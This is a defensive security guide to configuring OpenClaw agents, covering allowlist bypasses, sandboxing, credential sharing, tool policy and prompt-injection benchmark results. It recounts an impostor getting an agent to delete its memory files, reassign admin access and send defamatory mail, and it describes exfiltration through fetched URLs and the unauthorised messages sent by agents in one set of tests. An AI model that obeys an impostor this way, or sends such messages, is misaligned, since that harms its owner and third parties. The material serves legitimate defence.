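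Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the flaws in channel input to a recurring root cause, which is that the adapters recognised people by details those people could change. Their finer breakdown suggests that this explains only some of the flaws. It covers the 35 channel input advisories in their February snapshot, which contained 190 advisories in total. Thirteen were allowlist bypasses through changeable identity fields, 10 involved failures to verify that a message came from the chat service, and 12 involved leaked credentials or injected content. The proportions may differ among the 119 later advisories.

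The bypass was simple on Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that gives each user a permanent ID and an editable display name. Until a fix removed the name comparison, putting "alice" on the allowlist made the adapter accept both the user with that ID and anyone who changed their display name to "alice".

Telegram had the same fault with usernames. If a trusted contact gave up the name @alice, whoever registered it next would inherit that contact's access without having to impersonate anyone. OpenClaw's automated tests had checked that username matching worked. The fix reversed that check, which now confirms that a username doesn't grant access.

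Current versions are stricter about matching senders by name. Telegram's sender allowlists accept only numeric IDs, and Discord matches by name only if the owner turns on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The `toolsBySender` rules, which give particular senders different tools in a group, still accept a username or display name as a key, so an owner who sets them should use a stable ID instead.

A stable ID helps only if the message really came from the chat service. Some services deliver messages as web requests to the gateway, and in the 10 verification failures the adapter accepted such requests without properly checking their signature. An attacker who forges a request may be able to put the owner's ID in it, which would then match both the allowlist and any binding for the owner's direct chat. Routing in the running example is less exposed because its bindings depend on which account received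 the message, and a sender can't change that by editing a profile.

The gateway can also check the wrong ID, or check the right one too late. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) describes an error in `commands.allowFrom`, which was meant to list only senders but also accepted conversation IDs. Before version 2026.2.23 fixed this, an owner who listed a room there could have let everyone in it use commands. In July 2026, after the Texas A&M study ended, GitLab's *GHSA-77pv-3w4q-vrj5* (2026) reported that the adapter for QQ, a Chinese chat service, could run slash commands before checking the allowlist.

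### An impostor in a new chat

A model that has to recognise its owner can make the same mistake as the adapters. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email, Discord and unrestricted shell access. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, and people other than their owners could message them.

One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

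The researcher kept the false name but opened a new private channel with Ash, which this time accepted them as Chris. On their instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, took a new name and reassigned administrative access. The new channel did not include the earlier conversation, so Ash had no record of its suspicions. It identified the person mainly by display name and tone. A researcher later used the same method to make Ash send a defamatory warning about an invented person to its whole mailing list.

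This is evidence that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how often. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The circumstances are ordinary, though. Separate sessions protect strangers' privacy, but they also mean that an agent may have no record of having just refused someone.

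Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions so it can check the ID in every conversation. This would have exposed the false Chris in the private channel too. But the model still has to compare the IDs, and not every service provides a reliable one.

With the settings above, the gateway makes the comparison in code. An impostor who writes to main's bot has the wrong ID, so main never receives the message. The community bot would accept the message, but the public agent should give its owner no special powers, and `commands.allowFrom` would refuse the impostor's commands. Someone who took over the owner's Discord account would have the right ID and pass all these checks. An owner who can manage with WhatsApp alone could reduce that risk by disabling direct messages to main's Discord bot and removing the Discord ID from the command lists.

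## Giving the public agent its own files, credentials and container

The community bot accepts anyone, so the owner has to assume that some people will try to misuse the public agent. How much they can get depends on which files and logins the agent can reach. A new agent has its own folder and stored conversations, but its tools still run on the owner's computer with the gateway's permissions.

### What a separate workspace does

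According to OpenClaw, each agent's workspace contains its own `AGENTS.md` for instructions, `SOUL.md` for its persona and, optionally, `USER.md` for facts about the person it serves. It also holds the agent's notes and memory files. Main's `USER.md` may include the owner's address and the names of their children. If the owner created the public agent by copying main's workspace, those facts could enter the public agent's prompt, and it could reveal them without using any tool. It's safer to write the public agent's files from scratch and include only what could appear on the project's website.

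Without a sandbox, though, an agent can still use absolute paths to reach files outside its workspace. Suppose the owner gives public the `read` tool so that it can look up answers in the software's manual. A stranger in #help asks it to summarize `/home/owner/.openclaw/workspace/MEMORY.md`, which is main's memory file. If the model calls `read` with that path, the tool policy allows the call, so the gateway opens the file on the host and adds its contents to the prompt. The model can then post a summary in #help.

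With a sandbox and its default file settings, the model can make the same request, but the tool resolves the path inside the container. Main's workspace isn't there, so the tool returns an error and the stranger gets none of the file's contents, even if the model complies.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a small test of version 2026.9.3 with sandboxing off. An agent running a small Qwen model read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, but refused one request to create a file there. This access matches how OpenClaw's documentation describes an agent without a sandbox, although ClawBeat calls it a critical vulnerability.

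### Logins and keys

OpenClaw stores an agent's logins, mostly for model providers, in that agent's state directory, `~/.openclaw/agents/<agentId>/agent`. Two agents must never share a state directory, because their logins and sessions would collide. The `agentDir` setting can move this directory, so an owner who creates the public agent by copying the main agent's entry should check that the copy doesn't still contain main's `agentDir` line.

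Giving an agent its own directory no longer guarantees it a separate login. According to a copy of early-2026 documentation reposted by OpenClawBot, OpenClaw didn't share the main agent's credentials automatically. By July, a second agent whose own OAuth login (a sign-in through the provider's website) had expired could use the main agent's login for the same profile. Under the current rule, in OpenClaw's *Auth credential semantics*, an agent without its own login reads one from a store shared by all agents, `~/.openclaw/state/openclaw.sqlite`, and OpenClaw doesn't copy the secret into the agent's own store.

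As a result, a new public agent may answer before anyone has given it a key. Strangers don't see the login, because the gateway calls the model, but they can still run up the owner's bill or use up a quota that main needs.

The setting `agents.defaults.authInheritance` names an agent whose logins should become the shared ones when `openclaw doctor --fix` moves an older installation's logins into the shared store. If the main agent has no logins, the command moves the named agent's. If both have logins, it leaves both stores alone and prints a warning. The setting doesn't turn off inheritance for the public agent.

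Marking an API key with `copyToAgents: false` stops commands such as `openclaw agents add` from copying it to a new agent. But the new agent can still read the key from the shared store until it has a login of its own.

The owner should therefore create a new API key for public at the model provider, with a low spending limit if the provider offers one, and save it under public. If someone abuses the bot, the owner can revoke this key without interrupting main. Removing the key from OpenClaw might not stop the bot, because public would again have no login of its own and could fall back to the shared one.

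A fallback model can also lead the public agent back to the shared store. If the agent has a key for one provider but falls back to another provider's model, it may use the owner's login for the second provider. According to OpenClaw, writing `model` as a plain string in the current format gives the agent one model with no fallback. A separate setting, `utilityModel`, chooses a model for small tasks such as naming conversations. Setting it to an empty string makes the agent skip that extra model.

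Keys can also enter the sandbox. According to documentation from May 2026, commands there don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, where many owners keep API keys, but they can read anything listed under `sandbox.docker.env`. OpenClaw also keeps an agent's GitHub login out of the sandbox unless the owner sets `allowInSandbox: true`. With that setting, OpenClaw mounts the login read-only, so code in the container can't change it, but any code there can read and use the token.

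### Skills and plugin data

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular task. Some skills belong to one agent, but OpenClaw makes others available to every agent on the machine.

| Folder | Available to |
|---|---|
| `<workspace>/skills` | That agent |
| `<workspace>/.agents/skills` | That agent |
| `~/.agents/skills` | All agents |
| `~/.openclaw/skills` | All agents |
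| Folders listed in `skills.load.extraDirs` | All agents |

If the owner saves a skill for booking dentist appointments in `~/.openclaw/skills`, with their date of birth and insurance number in it, the public agent can load it too, even in a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Workspace access*, the gateway copies eligible skills into the container even when the agent's workspace is hidden from it. The copies are read-only in a local container, so a stranger could learn the insurance number but couldn't rewrite the skill.

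The owner can prevent this by setting `skills: []` in the public agent's entry, which gives it no skills. If the owner leaves the line out, the agent inherits any default list. If the agent needs one skill, the owner can list only that one, because an agent's own list replaces the default list rather than adding to it.

Shared folders also spread bad skills. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers found 341 malicious skills in ClawHub, the public registry, early in 2026, and that the count later passed 800, about a fifth of the registry. The skills targeted a plaintext file of keys that the software used at the time. Auth0 has an interest in the problem because it sells login services, but the numbers are still a good reason not to install a skill for every agent when only main needs it.

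Plugins may keep their own data outside any workspace, and OpenClaw warns that adding a second agent doesn't automatically split every plugin's store. Its example is Memory Wiki, which compiles what agents learn into a wiki and needs a separate vault for each agent that shouldn't share that knowledge. An owner who uses such a plugin for main should check whether its data is separated by agent before connecting the public bot, because the plugin might reveal what main's files contain even though the container hides the files themselves.

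### Which sessions run in the sandbox

The `mode` setting controls when the sandbox applies. With `off`, the default, tools run on the host. With `all`, every session uses the sandbox. The value in between, `non-main`, is easy to misread when one agent is called main.

OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* explains that the `non-main` exception applies to each agent's main session, not to the agent named main. Setting `non-main` for the whole gateway therefore leaves the public agent's main session, `agent:public:main`, on the host, so it does not contain that agent completely.

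Sessions with strangers in #help or in a direct chat should still run in the container. But if the owner opened the public agent's main session from the gateway's control page and asked it to review a stranger's bug report, an instruction planted in the report would reach an agent whose tools run on the host. With `all`, nobody has to work out which session a message belongs to.

An agent's own sandbox mode overrides the gateway's default, so the public agent can use `all` while the main agent uses `off`. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* includes an example with these settings.

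Public's commands can still run outside the sandbox in two cases. First, an administrator can switch the sandbox off for one chat, perhaps to find out why a tool fails. It then stays off through restarts and resets until someone clears the setting. Second, elevated mode runs shell commands outside the sandbox for approved senders. Public doesn't need this mode, so the owner should turn it off in public's entry.

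### How many containers to run

The `scope` setting controls which sessions share a container. The default, `agent`, creates one container per agent. The `session` option creates one per session, and `shared` puts every agent's sandboxed sessions in the same container.

If main's group chats also run in a sandbox, `shared` removes much of the separation, because the agents then share a workspace as well as a container, according to OpenClaw. A stranger could ask public to list the files there and find a spreadsheet that main was editing for the owner, or ask it to save a file that main would later read. Under `shared`, OpenClaw also ignores each agent's own container settings. If the gateway's default gives containers network access because main needs it, public gets access too, even if its own entry disables it.

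In the running example, main doesn't use a sandbox, so `shared` would cause no problems until the owner added a third agent for the family and sandboxed it too.

The choice for public is between `agent` and `session`. Strangers can send attachments, and the gateway copies them into the sandbox's workspace under `media/inbound`. With `agent`, a log file that one person sends privately would be in the same folder tree as everyone else's files, and another person could ask the bot to read it. With `session`, each private conversation has its own container and files. People in #help still share a container and files because they share the room's session.

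This also helps with the memory problem that separate sessions don't solve. If the agent's workspace is hidden from the sandbox, a `MEMORY.md` that the public agent writes with its file tools stays in the current conversation's container workspace, and the next stranger's session doesn't use it.

### What the container can reach

The container's view of files depends mainly on `workspaceAccess`.

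| Value | What the tools can use |
|---|---|
| `none` (default) | A separate folder under `~/.openclaw/sandboxes`, which they can read and write |
| `ro` | The agent's workspace, read-only, at `/agent`; the tools for writing and editing files are off |
| `rw` | The agent's workspace at `/workspace`, with full write access |

For a public agent, `rw` is a bad choice because a stranger could get the agent to rewrite its own instruction files, which would affect everyone who used it later. `ro` prevents that but lets strangers read every file in the workspace. `none` avoids both problems, but the agent then can't open a manual kept in its workspace.

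The owner can add the manual back with a mount, which makes one host folder available at a chosen path in the container. Each mount has its own read-only or writable setting, independent of `workspaceAccess`. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* favors mounts over a list of permitted paths because the container enforces them for every process inside it. A path list checked only by the file tools wouldn't stop a shell command from opening a forbidden file.

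Each agent's container gets the mounts set for the whole gateway as well as its own. If the owner mounts their notes folder under `agents.defaults`, intending it for a sandboxed work agent, the public agent's container gets the notes too, even though they aren't listed in its own entry. Private folders therefore belong in the entry of the agent that needs them.

By default, the container has no network access. The gateway does, so the public agent can still reach Discord and the model provider. The restriction stops code inside the container from sending data elsewhere, downloading an attacker's program or probing other devices on the owner's home network. It doesn't stop the agent from posting a file's contents in its reply, so it still matters which files are in the container.

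### Settings for the public agent

These lines extend the two agents' entries in the routing configuration. They don't yet choose public's tools.

```json5
{
  agents: {
    ownership: "explicit",
    entries: {
      main: {
        workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace",
        sandbox: { mode: "off" },
      },
      public: {
        workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace-public",
        model: "PROVIDER/MODEL",
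        utilityModel: "",
        skills: [],
        sandbox: {
          mode: "all",
          scope: "session",
          workspaceAccess: "none",
          docker: {
            network: "none",
            memory: "512m",
            cpus: 1,
            pidsLimit: 256,
            binds: [
              "/home/owner/.openclaw/workspace-public/manual:/manual:ro",
            ],
          },
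          prune: { idleHours: 2 },
        },
        tools: { elevated: { enabled: false } },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The manual is in a subfolder of the public agent's workspace because OpenClaw accepts mounts from outside it only when `dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources` is enabled. The limits on memory, processor time and number of processes keep one conversation from slowing down the whole computer.

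Each restriction takes something away from public.

| Setting | Cost |
|---|---|
| `mode: "all"` | The owner has to install Docker or Podman, two programs that run containers, and build an image |
| `scope: "session"` | A busy bot creates many containers, and the agent can't reuse a file from another conversation |
| `workspaceAccess: "none"` | File tools can't open the agent's workspace or save lasting notes there |
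| `network: "none"` | Code in the container can't install packages or download anything |
| `skills: []` | The agent has to work from its instructions and the manual |
| `elevated: { enabled: false }` | The owner can't use public to run commands on the host either |

Most of this separation has few drawbacks for a question-answering bot. The most likely problem is the number of containers. OpenClaw normally removes a container after 24 idle hours, so if sixty people message the bot privately in one day, there could be sixty idle containers. An idle limit of two hours is a reasonable compromise, and an owner whose public agent has no file or shell tools could just as well use the `agent` scope.

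Docker creates each container from a template called an image. The default image in OpenClaw's *Images and setup* is now based on Debian 13, after replacing a Debian 12 image in autumn 2026. Anyone upgrading has to build the new image first, unless they had chosen a custom one. If the default image is missing, a run that needs it stops with an error instead of moving to the host, so strangers get no answer but nothing is exposed.

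The standard image includes Python and Git but not Node, which some skills need. `setupCommand`, which runs once in a new container, can install missing software, but IT-Huset's *Custom Sandbox Images* points out that this needs network access and a writable system, and that the container then keeps both permanently. Building the software into a custom image takes longer but preserves the restrictions on network access and writing.

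Existing containers keep their old settings until the owner runs `openclaw sandbox recreate --agent public`.

### How strong the containment is

OpenClaw has described the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", and the Texas A&M researchers counted 39 advisories about the container boundary. The default container is still fairly strict. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it has no network, its system files are read-only, and its processes run as an ordinary user without special privileges.

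A container's own settings can expose the host. For example, if the owner mounted Docker's control socket, code inside the container could make Docker start a second container with the host's whole disk attached. According to IT-Huset, OpenClaw has refused such configurations at startup since version 2026.2.16, including mounts of sensitive host folders, use of the host's network, and containers without Docker's usual limits on what programs can request from the operating system.

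A mount's path can also lead to a different folder through a symbolic link. In an example from OpenClaw, `/workspace/run-link/new-file` looks harmless, but `run-link` links to `/var/run`, where Docker's socket normally is. OpenClaw checks the path as written, then follows any links and checks the resulting path, even if the final file doesn't exist yet. The owner can relax the rule about which folders are allowed, but can't turn off the list of forbidden credential and system folders.

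A Docker container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and these checks can't fix a flaw in it. An attacker who could run code in public's container might use such a flaw to reach main's files. gVisor, an open-source container runtime, makes this harder by putting its own kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's requests itself, so far fewer reach the host's kernel.

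*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), published on the gVisor project's blog in April, shows OpenClaw running this way. Perot and Chen put three agent programs, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, into separate gVisor containers on one rented machine. The agents shared a private chat server and used models running on the same machine. The server and the models also had their own gVisor containers. OpenClaw could operate a Chrome browser inside its container. For Hermes, Perot and Chen put code execution, a second browser and a web crawler into additional containers.

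The demonstration is good evidence of compatibility, but it didn't test security because it didn't include an attack. Perot and Chen admit that the arrangement makes little practical sense, and they warn against using its settings for real deployments. The demonstration's OpenClaw configuration lets anyone send direct messages and disables a login check on the control page.

Perot and Chen enclose the whole OpenClaw gateway, while OpenClaw's sandbox encloses the tools of one agent. If the owner put the running example's gateway into a single gVisor container, the host would be safer, but main's and public's files would share that container, so public's tools would still need their own boundary. The arrangement for Hermes is closer to what the owner needs, because the agent program and the code it runs are in different containers.

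OpenClaw's sandbox settings don't let the owner choose a container runtime. Docker can use gVisor by default for every container it starts, which should include the public agent's sandbox, but the owner would have to test that the file tools still work.

Another option is OpenClaw's SSH backend, which runs an agent's tools on a different computer. A stranger who broke out of the tools' environment would then be on that computer, not the one with main's files. The owner has to secure the remote computer separately, because the Docker settings don't apply there and `workspaceAccess` alone doesn't make folders read-only for shell commands.

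For a bot that only reads a manual, Docker's default restrictions are probably enough, because a stranger can't easily attack the kernel through it. If the owner wants the public agent to run code that strangers send, gVisor or a separate machine is worth setting up. Neither protects the gateway process, which handles every stranger's message before any container is involved.

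## Choosing the public agent's tools

The container limits what the public agent's tools can reach, while the tool policy determines which tools it has. The owner should write that policy on the assumption that a stranger will sometimes get the model to do what they want. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues more generally for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the system around it, because making models more resistant helps but isn't enough.

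### How often attacks still succeed

The best current models resist nearly all known prompt injections. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public contests for writing injections and builds a benchmark from attacks that worked against many models. In each test, an agent works on a realistic task, and the material it must process contains a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent does serious harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files.

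| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers 1,810 attacks from the same contests. Fable 5.1 did best, with attacks against it succeeding in five of 7,124 runs.

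A fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic later reported 4.8% on a set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The test conditions also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

Attackers who adapt succeed much more often. Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures, in 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes that check tool results for injected instructions, the rate fell to 2.05%, but attacks still succeeded in 18 scenarios. Without probes, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so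 an owner can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

Anthropic points out that this test favours the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios and can try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target and risks detection. Those limits protect a public bot less, because anyone can install OpenClaw and practise on a copy, and the owner may not read the bot's private chats for weeks. But a bot that answers questions from a manual gives an attacker fewer openings than a coding agent does, so the 9% figure doesn't predict the risk for such a bot.

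The strongest evidence on the other side is that attacks on Opus 5 had a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder also reported. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so someone who uses the same model through OpenClaw can't assume the same probes are in place. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

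Most of these tests hide the instruction in a document or web page, but a stranger in #help talks to the public agent directly, as its user. OpenAI also tests this case by having an automated attacker pose as a user and try to override the developer's instructions. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks, compared with 99.79% of the hidden ones. OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker, so a person with a new idea may succeed more often than the automated attacker did.

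A model that resists hidden instructions may still comply with a malicious user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But in tests of agents without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

The program around the model also affects the risk. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 tests on OpenClaw and five products based on it. The tests covered 13 kinds of attack, from mapping a network to stealing data. Attempts to find accounts, services and sensitive files succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. The researchers explain that the commands used in these attempts are hard to block because they look like ordinary maintenance.

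OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini allowed 71.4% of the reconnaissance attacks but none of the attempts to steal data. With Kimi K2.5, it allowed 20% of the attempts to steal data and 28.57% of the attempts to get credentials. KimiClaw, a hosted version that also uses Kimi K2.5, allowed 66.67% of the attempts to spread to other machines, while OpenClaw with the same model allowed 8.33%. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the framework, including its tools and how long it lets the agent continue.

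These percentages probably rest on very few cases, since 20% and 28.57% match one success in five and two in seven. Newer models have also overtaken both models tested. The comparison between OpenClaw and KimiClaw is still useful, because an owner can't fix the model but can change what the gateway lets it do.

### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The resulting design test is that no agent should have all three properties.

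In October 2025, Meta published a similar test called the "Agents Rule of Two". Its third property also covers changing things, such as files or settings. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work without human supervision.

| Property | main | public |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail, calendar and files | None, if its prompt and container hold nothing private |
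| Untrusted input | Mail and web pages | Every message |
| A way to send data out | Mail, chat messages and the shell | Its replies |

Main fails the test because it reads mail and web pages, even though strangers can't write to it. Anthropic says any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. The owner could reduce the risk by requiring approval before main sends mail or runs a command, though this would be less convenient.

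The public agent necessarily has two of the three properties, because it receives messages from people the owner doesn't trust and its replies can carry data back to them. Preventing data theft therefore depends on keeping private data away from the agent, including what other strangers have told it.

An agent that passes the test can still do damage, because any two of the properties may be enough. An agent that holds no secrets but has untrusted input and a networked shell could attack other people's servers from the owner's address. An agent with private data and untrusted input could delete the data without sending it anywhere. For each tool, the owner should therefore also consider what would happen if a stranger chose its inputs.

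### How the gateway works out the list of tools

OpenClaw filters the available tools through eight stages, in this order:

| Stage | Where the owner sets it |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool profile, a named set such as `coding` or `messaging` | `tools.profile`, or the agent's own `tools.profile` |
| 2. Profile for a model provider | `tools.byProvider`, globally or for the agent |
| 3. Global policy | `tools.allow` and `tools.deny` |
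| 4. Global policy for a model provider | `allow` and `deny` under `tools.byProvider` |
| 5. Agent's policy | `allow` and `deny` in the agent's `tools` |
| 6. Agent's policy for a model provider | `allow` and `deny` under the agent's `tools.byProvider` |
| 7. Sandbox policy | `tools.sandbox.tools`, globally or for the agent |
| 8. Subagent policy, for helpers that an agent starts | `tools.subagents.tools` |

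A later stage can remove tools but can't restore one that an earlier stage denied. If A₁ to A₈ are the tools that each stage allows, and D₁ to D₈ are the tools it denies, the result is:

`available tools ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ A₈, minus (D₁ ∪ … ∪ D₈)`

A tool has to pass the allow list at every stage that has one, and a denial at any stage removes it. If the owner denies `browser` globally, adding it to the public agent's allow list has no effect.

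An agent's own profile and sandbox policy, though, replace the global ones instead of adding to them. An agent with the `coding` profile gets the coding tools even if the global profile is `messaging`. If the owner denies `cron`, the scheduling tool, only in the global `tools.sandbox.tools` and later gives the public agent its own sandbox list, the denial no longer applies to that agent.

One of OpenClaw's examples gives a support agent the `messaging` profile and an allow list containing only `slack`, and describes the result as messaging tools plus Slack. But under the formula, the agent would have Slack at most. If an allow list can add to a profile, an agent with `allow: ["read"]` under a global `coding` profile might keep other coding tools. An explicit deny list protects the owner under either reading, because denial always takes precedence.

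If public's allow list leaves it with no tools, for instance because the owner misspelled `read`, OpenClaw stops before it sends the prompt to the model. The bot then gives strangers no answer, which is better than answering from memory as if it had checked the manual.

A working allow list also keeps the public agent from automatically getting tools that the owner adds later. Suppose the owner connects a calendar to the gateway through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to give models outside tools. OpenClaw applies the same policy to MCP tools, under names such as `docs__read_docs`. If the public agent had only a deny list, it could get the calendar tools as soon as the owner connected them, because they wouldn't be on the list.

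### The tools left by OpenClaw's "public" profile

OpenClaw documents a sample profile for an agent named "public", which it describes as messaging only, with no filesystem access. Its allow list has ten entries:

- five session tools: `sessions_list`, `sessions_history`, `sessions_send`, `sessions_spawn` and `session_status`
- four chat services: `whatsapp`, `telegram`, `slack` and `discord`
- `gateway`, the tool for controlling the gateway itself

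The deny list has twelve entries: `read`, `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch`, `exec`, `process`, `browser`, `canvas`, `nodes`, `cron`, `gateway` and `image`. Only `gateway` is also on the allow list, and the agent doesn't get it because a denial overrides an allowance. The other eleven denials change nothing under the formula, because those tools weren't on the allow list.

That leaves at most nine tools, the five for sessions and the four named after chat services. There may be fewer, because an entry adds nothing if no installed plugin provides the tool, and the sandbox stage can remove others.

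The double entry for `gateway` is harmless as written, but someone tidying the file might delete the deny list because the allow list seems to make it redundant. The public agent could then get the gateway tool, and a stranger might use it to change the rules that restrict the agent.

The profile also isn't right for the bot in the open server. It gives the agent session tools, which could connect it to other agents' conversations, and chat tools that it doesn't need for ordinary replies. But it denies `read`, so the bot couldn't open the manual. Another OpenClaw example, which allows only `read`, is a better starting point.

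### Which tools public needs

The bot answers questions about the software, so it needs `read` to look up the manual. In the container from the previous section, this tool can't open main's files. It can open attachments from the same conversation, so people in #help shouldn't post logs that contain passwords. The owner should list the manual's files in public's instructions, since the agent will have no shell command to find them.

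Shell access through `exec` makes several other restrictions pointless. One OpenClaw example, headed "Shell execution with filesystem tools disabled", allows `exec` but denies `write` and `edit`. That agent can still change any file the shell can write to, because ordinary shell commands can do the same work. The public agent can answer from a manual without `exec` or `process`, which manages background commands. If the owner wants it to test code that strangers send, the container has to provide the protection.

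Web fetching can send data as well as retrieve it. A stranger could ask the agent to put information it has into a web address, such as `https://example.com/?note=...`, and open it. Whoever runs the site would find the note in the server's log. A fetching tool that runs in the gateway also bypasses the container's network block, so it might reach a router or another device on the owner's home network. If the public agent needs current release notes, the owner can copy them into the manual folder.

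A browser lets an agent click buttons, submit forms and possibly use accounts that are already logged in. Anthropic reports that some attacks on browser agents still succeed against its recent models without additional safeguards. In a separate test of agents that operate a graphical screen, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool use. A question-answering bot doesn't need a browser enough to justify the risk.

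Scheduling, which OpenClaw calls `cron`, lets an agent arrange future runs. A stranger who got access to it could make the bot repeat an insult or an expensive task every hour. Removing that person from the server might not stop the job, because a scheduled run starts without a new message for the admission rules to block. The owner can schedule regular announcements through main instead.

The `gateway` tool should always stay off, since the public agent's other limits depend on the gateway's configuration. The same goes for `nodes`, which lets an agent use other devices connected to the gateway.

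Elevated execution is a mode of `exec` rather than a separate tool. The public agent has no shell, so elevated mode has no effect there, but the earlier `elevated: { enabled: false }` line is worth keeping in case someone later adds `exec` for a test.

The file-changing tools, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`, don't help the bot answer questions. They would be less dangerous in this container, where each conversation has its own files, but in #help one person could still use them to change a file that another person had posted.

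### Where the message tool can send

According to OpenClaw, the `message` tool can by default send to other conversations and chat services as well as the current one. A stranger in #help could therefore try to make the public agent send a private message to another member of the server.

Two settings under `tools.message.crossContext` limit this. In their names, "provider" means a chat service rather than a model company.

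| Setting | Effect when `false` |
|---|---|
| `allowAcrossProviders` | The tool can't send from Discord to another chat service, such as WhatsApp |
| `allowWithinProvider` | The tool can't send to a different conversation on the same service |

Turning off only the first would protect the owner's WhatsApp contacts but still let the tool send messages to other Discord conversations. With both off, the tool can send only to the current conversation. OpenClaw's example of a restricted family agent uses this combination.

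An agent can also send messages it shouldn't when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking contacts, where every task also had a safe solution. GPT-6 Astra sent unauthorised messages in 1.7% of these tests. Giving it a policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced the rate only to 1.4%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary use should produce fewer mistakes.

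Public doesn't need the tool, because the gateway delivers the agent's final answer to the conversation where the question came from. The owner should send a test question in #help to confirm that answers still arrive. If the bot later needs `message`, perhaps to post progress reports during a long task, the owner should first make sure both settings are off. Those settings don't restrict session tools, which are a separate way to reach other conversations.

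With these choices, public's `tools` block becomes:

```json5
tools: {
  allow: ["read"],
  deny: [
    "exec", "process", "write", "edit", "apply_patch",
    "web_fetch", "web_search", "browser",
    "cron", "gateway", "nodes", "message",
    "sessions_list", "sessions_history", "sessions_send", "sessions_spawn",
  ],
  message: {
    crossContext: {
      allowWithinProvider: false,
      allowAcrossProviders: false,
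    },
  },
  elevated: { enabled: false },
},
```

By the formula, `read` is the only tool left, unless another stage removes it. The deny list and the `crossContext` settings are there in case someone later edits the file to add a profile or extend the allow list.

### What a stranger can still make public do

Even with this set of tools, a stranger who gains complete control over what the model writes can use the bot's name and reputation to insult people, spread a rumour about a member of the server or recommend a harmful command as the official fix for a bug. The last of these may be the most serious, because people come to the bot for instructions and may run the command on their own computers.

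Private chats limit this harm, since the person manipulating the bot is usually the only one who sees the result. In #help, everyone shares a session, so one person's planted instruction could affect the answer to someone else's question an hour later. The tool policy can't prevent that, because the bot has to be able to answer questions. The owner can reduce the damage by telling users to check commands against the published manual, and by denying the Discord bot permission to delete messages or mention everyone at once.

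The stranger can also get the bot to reveal whatever is in its prompt or container, including its instructions, its persona, the manual and, in #help, the room's earlier conversation and attachments. A line such as "never reveal these instructions" may discourage casual attempts, but it can't be relied on to protect a secret. Anything that would matter if it leaked, such as the names of moderators or an unpublished security flaw, should stay out of public's instruction files.

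Finally, a stranger can spend the owner's money, because model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, a 1,000-token answer to a 20,000-token prompt costs about 20 cents, before any discount for repeated text.

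Tool use multiplies that cost because the gateway calls the model again after each result. If a stranger asks the bot to read ten sections of the manual one after another, the gateway makes eleven calls. At 20,000 input tokens each, the calls would cost $1.76 for input alone, and more in practice because each section makes the next prompt longer. Five hundred such requests would cost at least $880. In their two-week trial of OpenClaw agents, Shapira and colleagues saw agents repeat actions in loops and saw uncontrolled use of resources.

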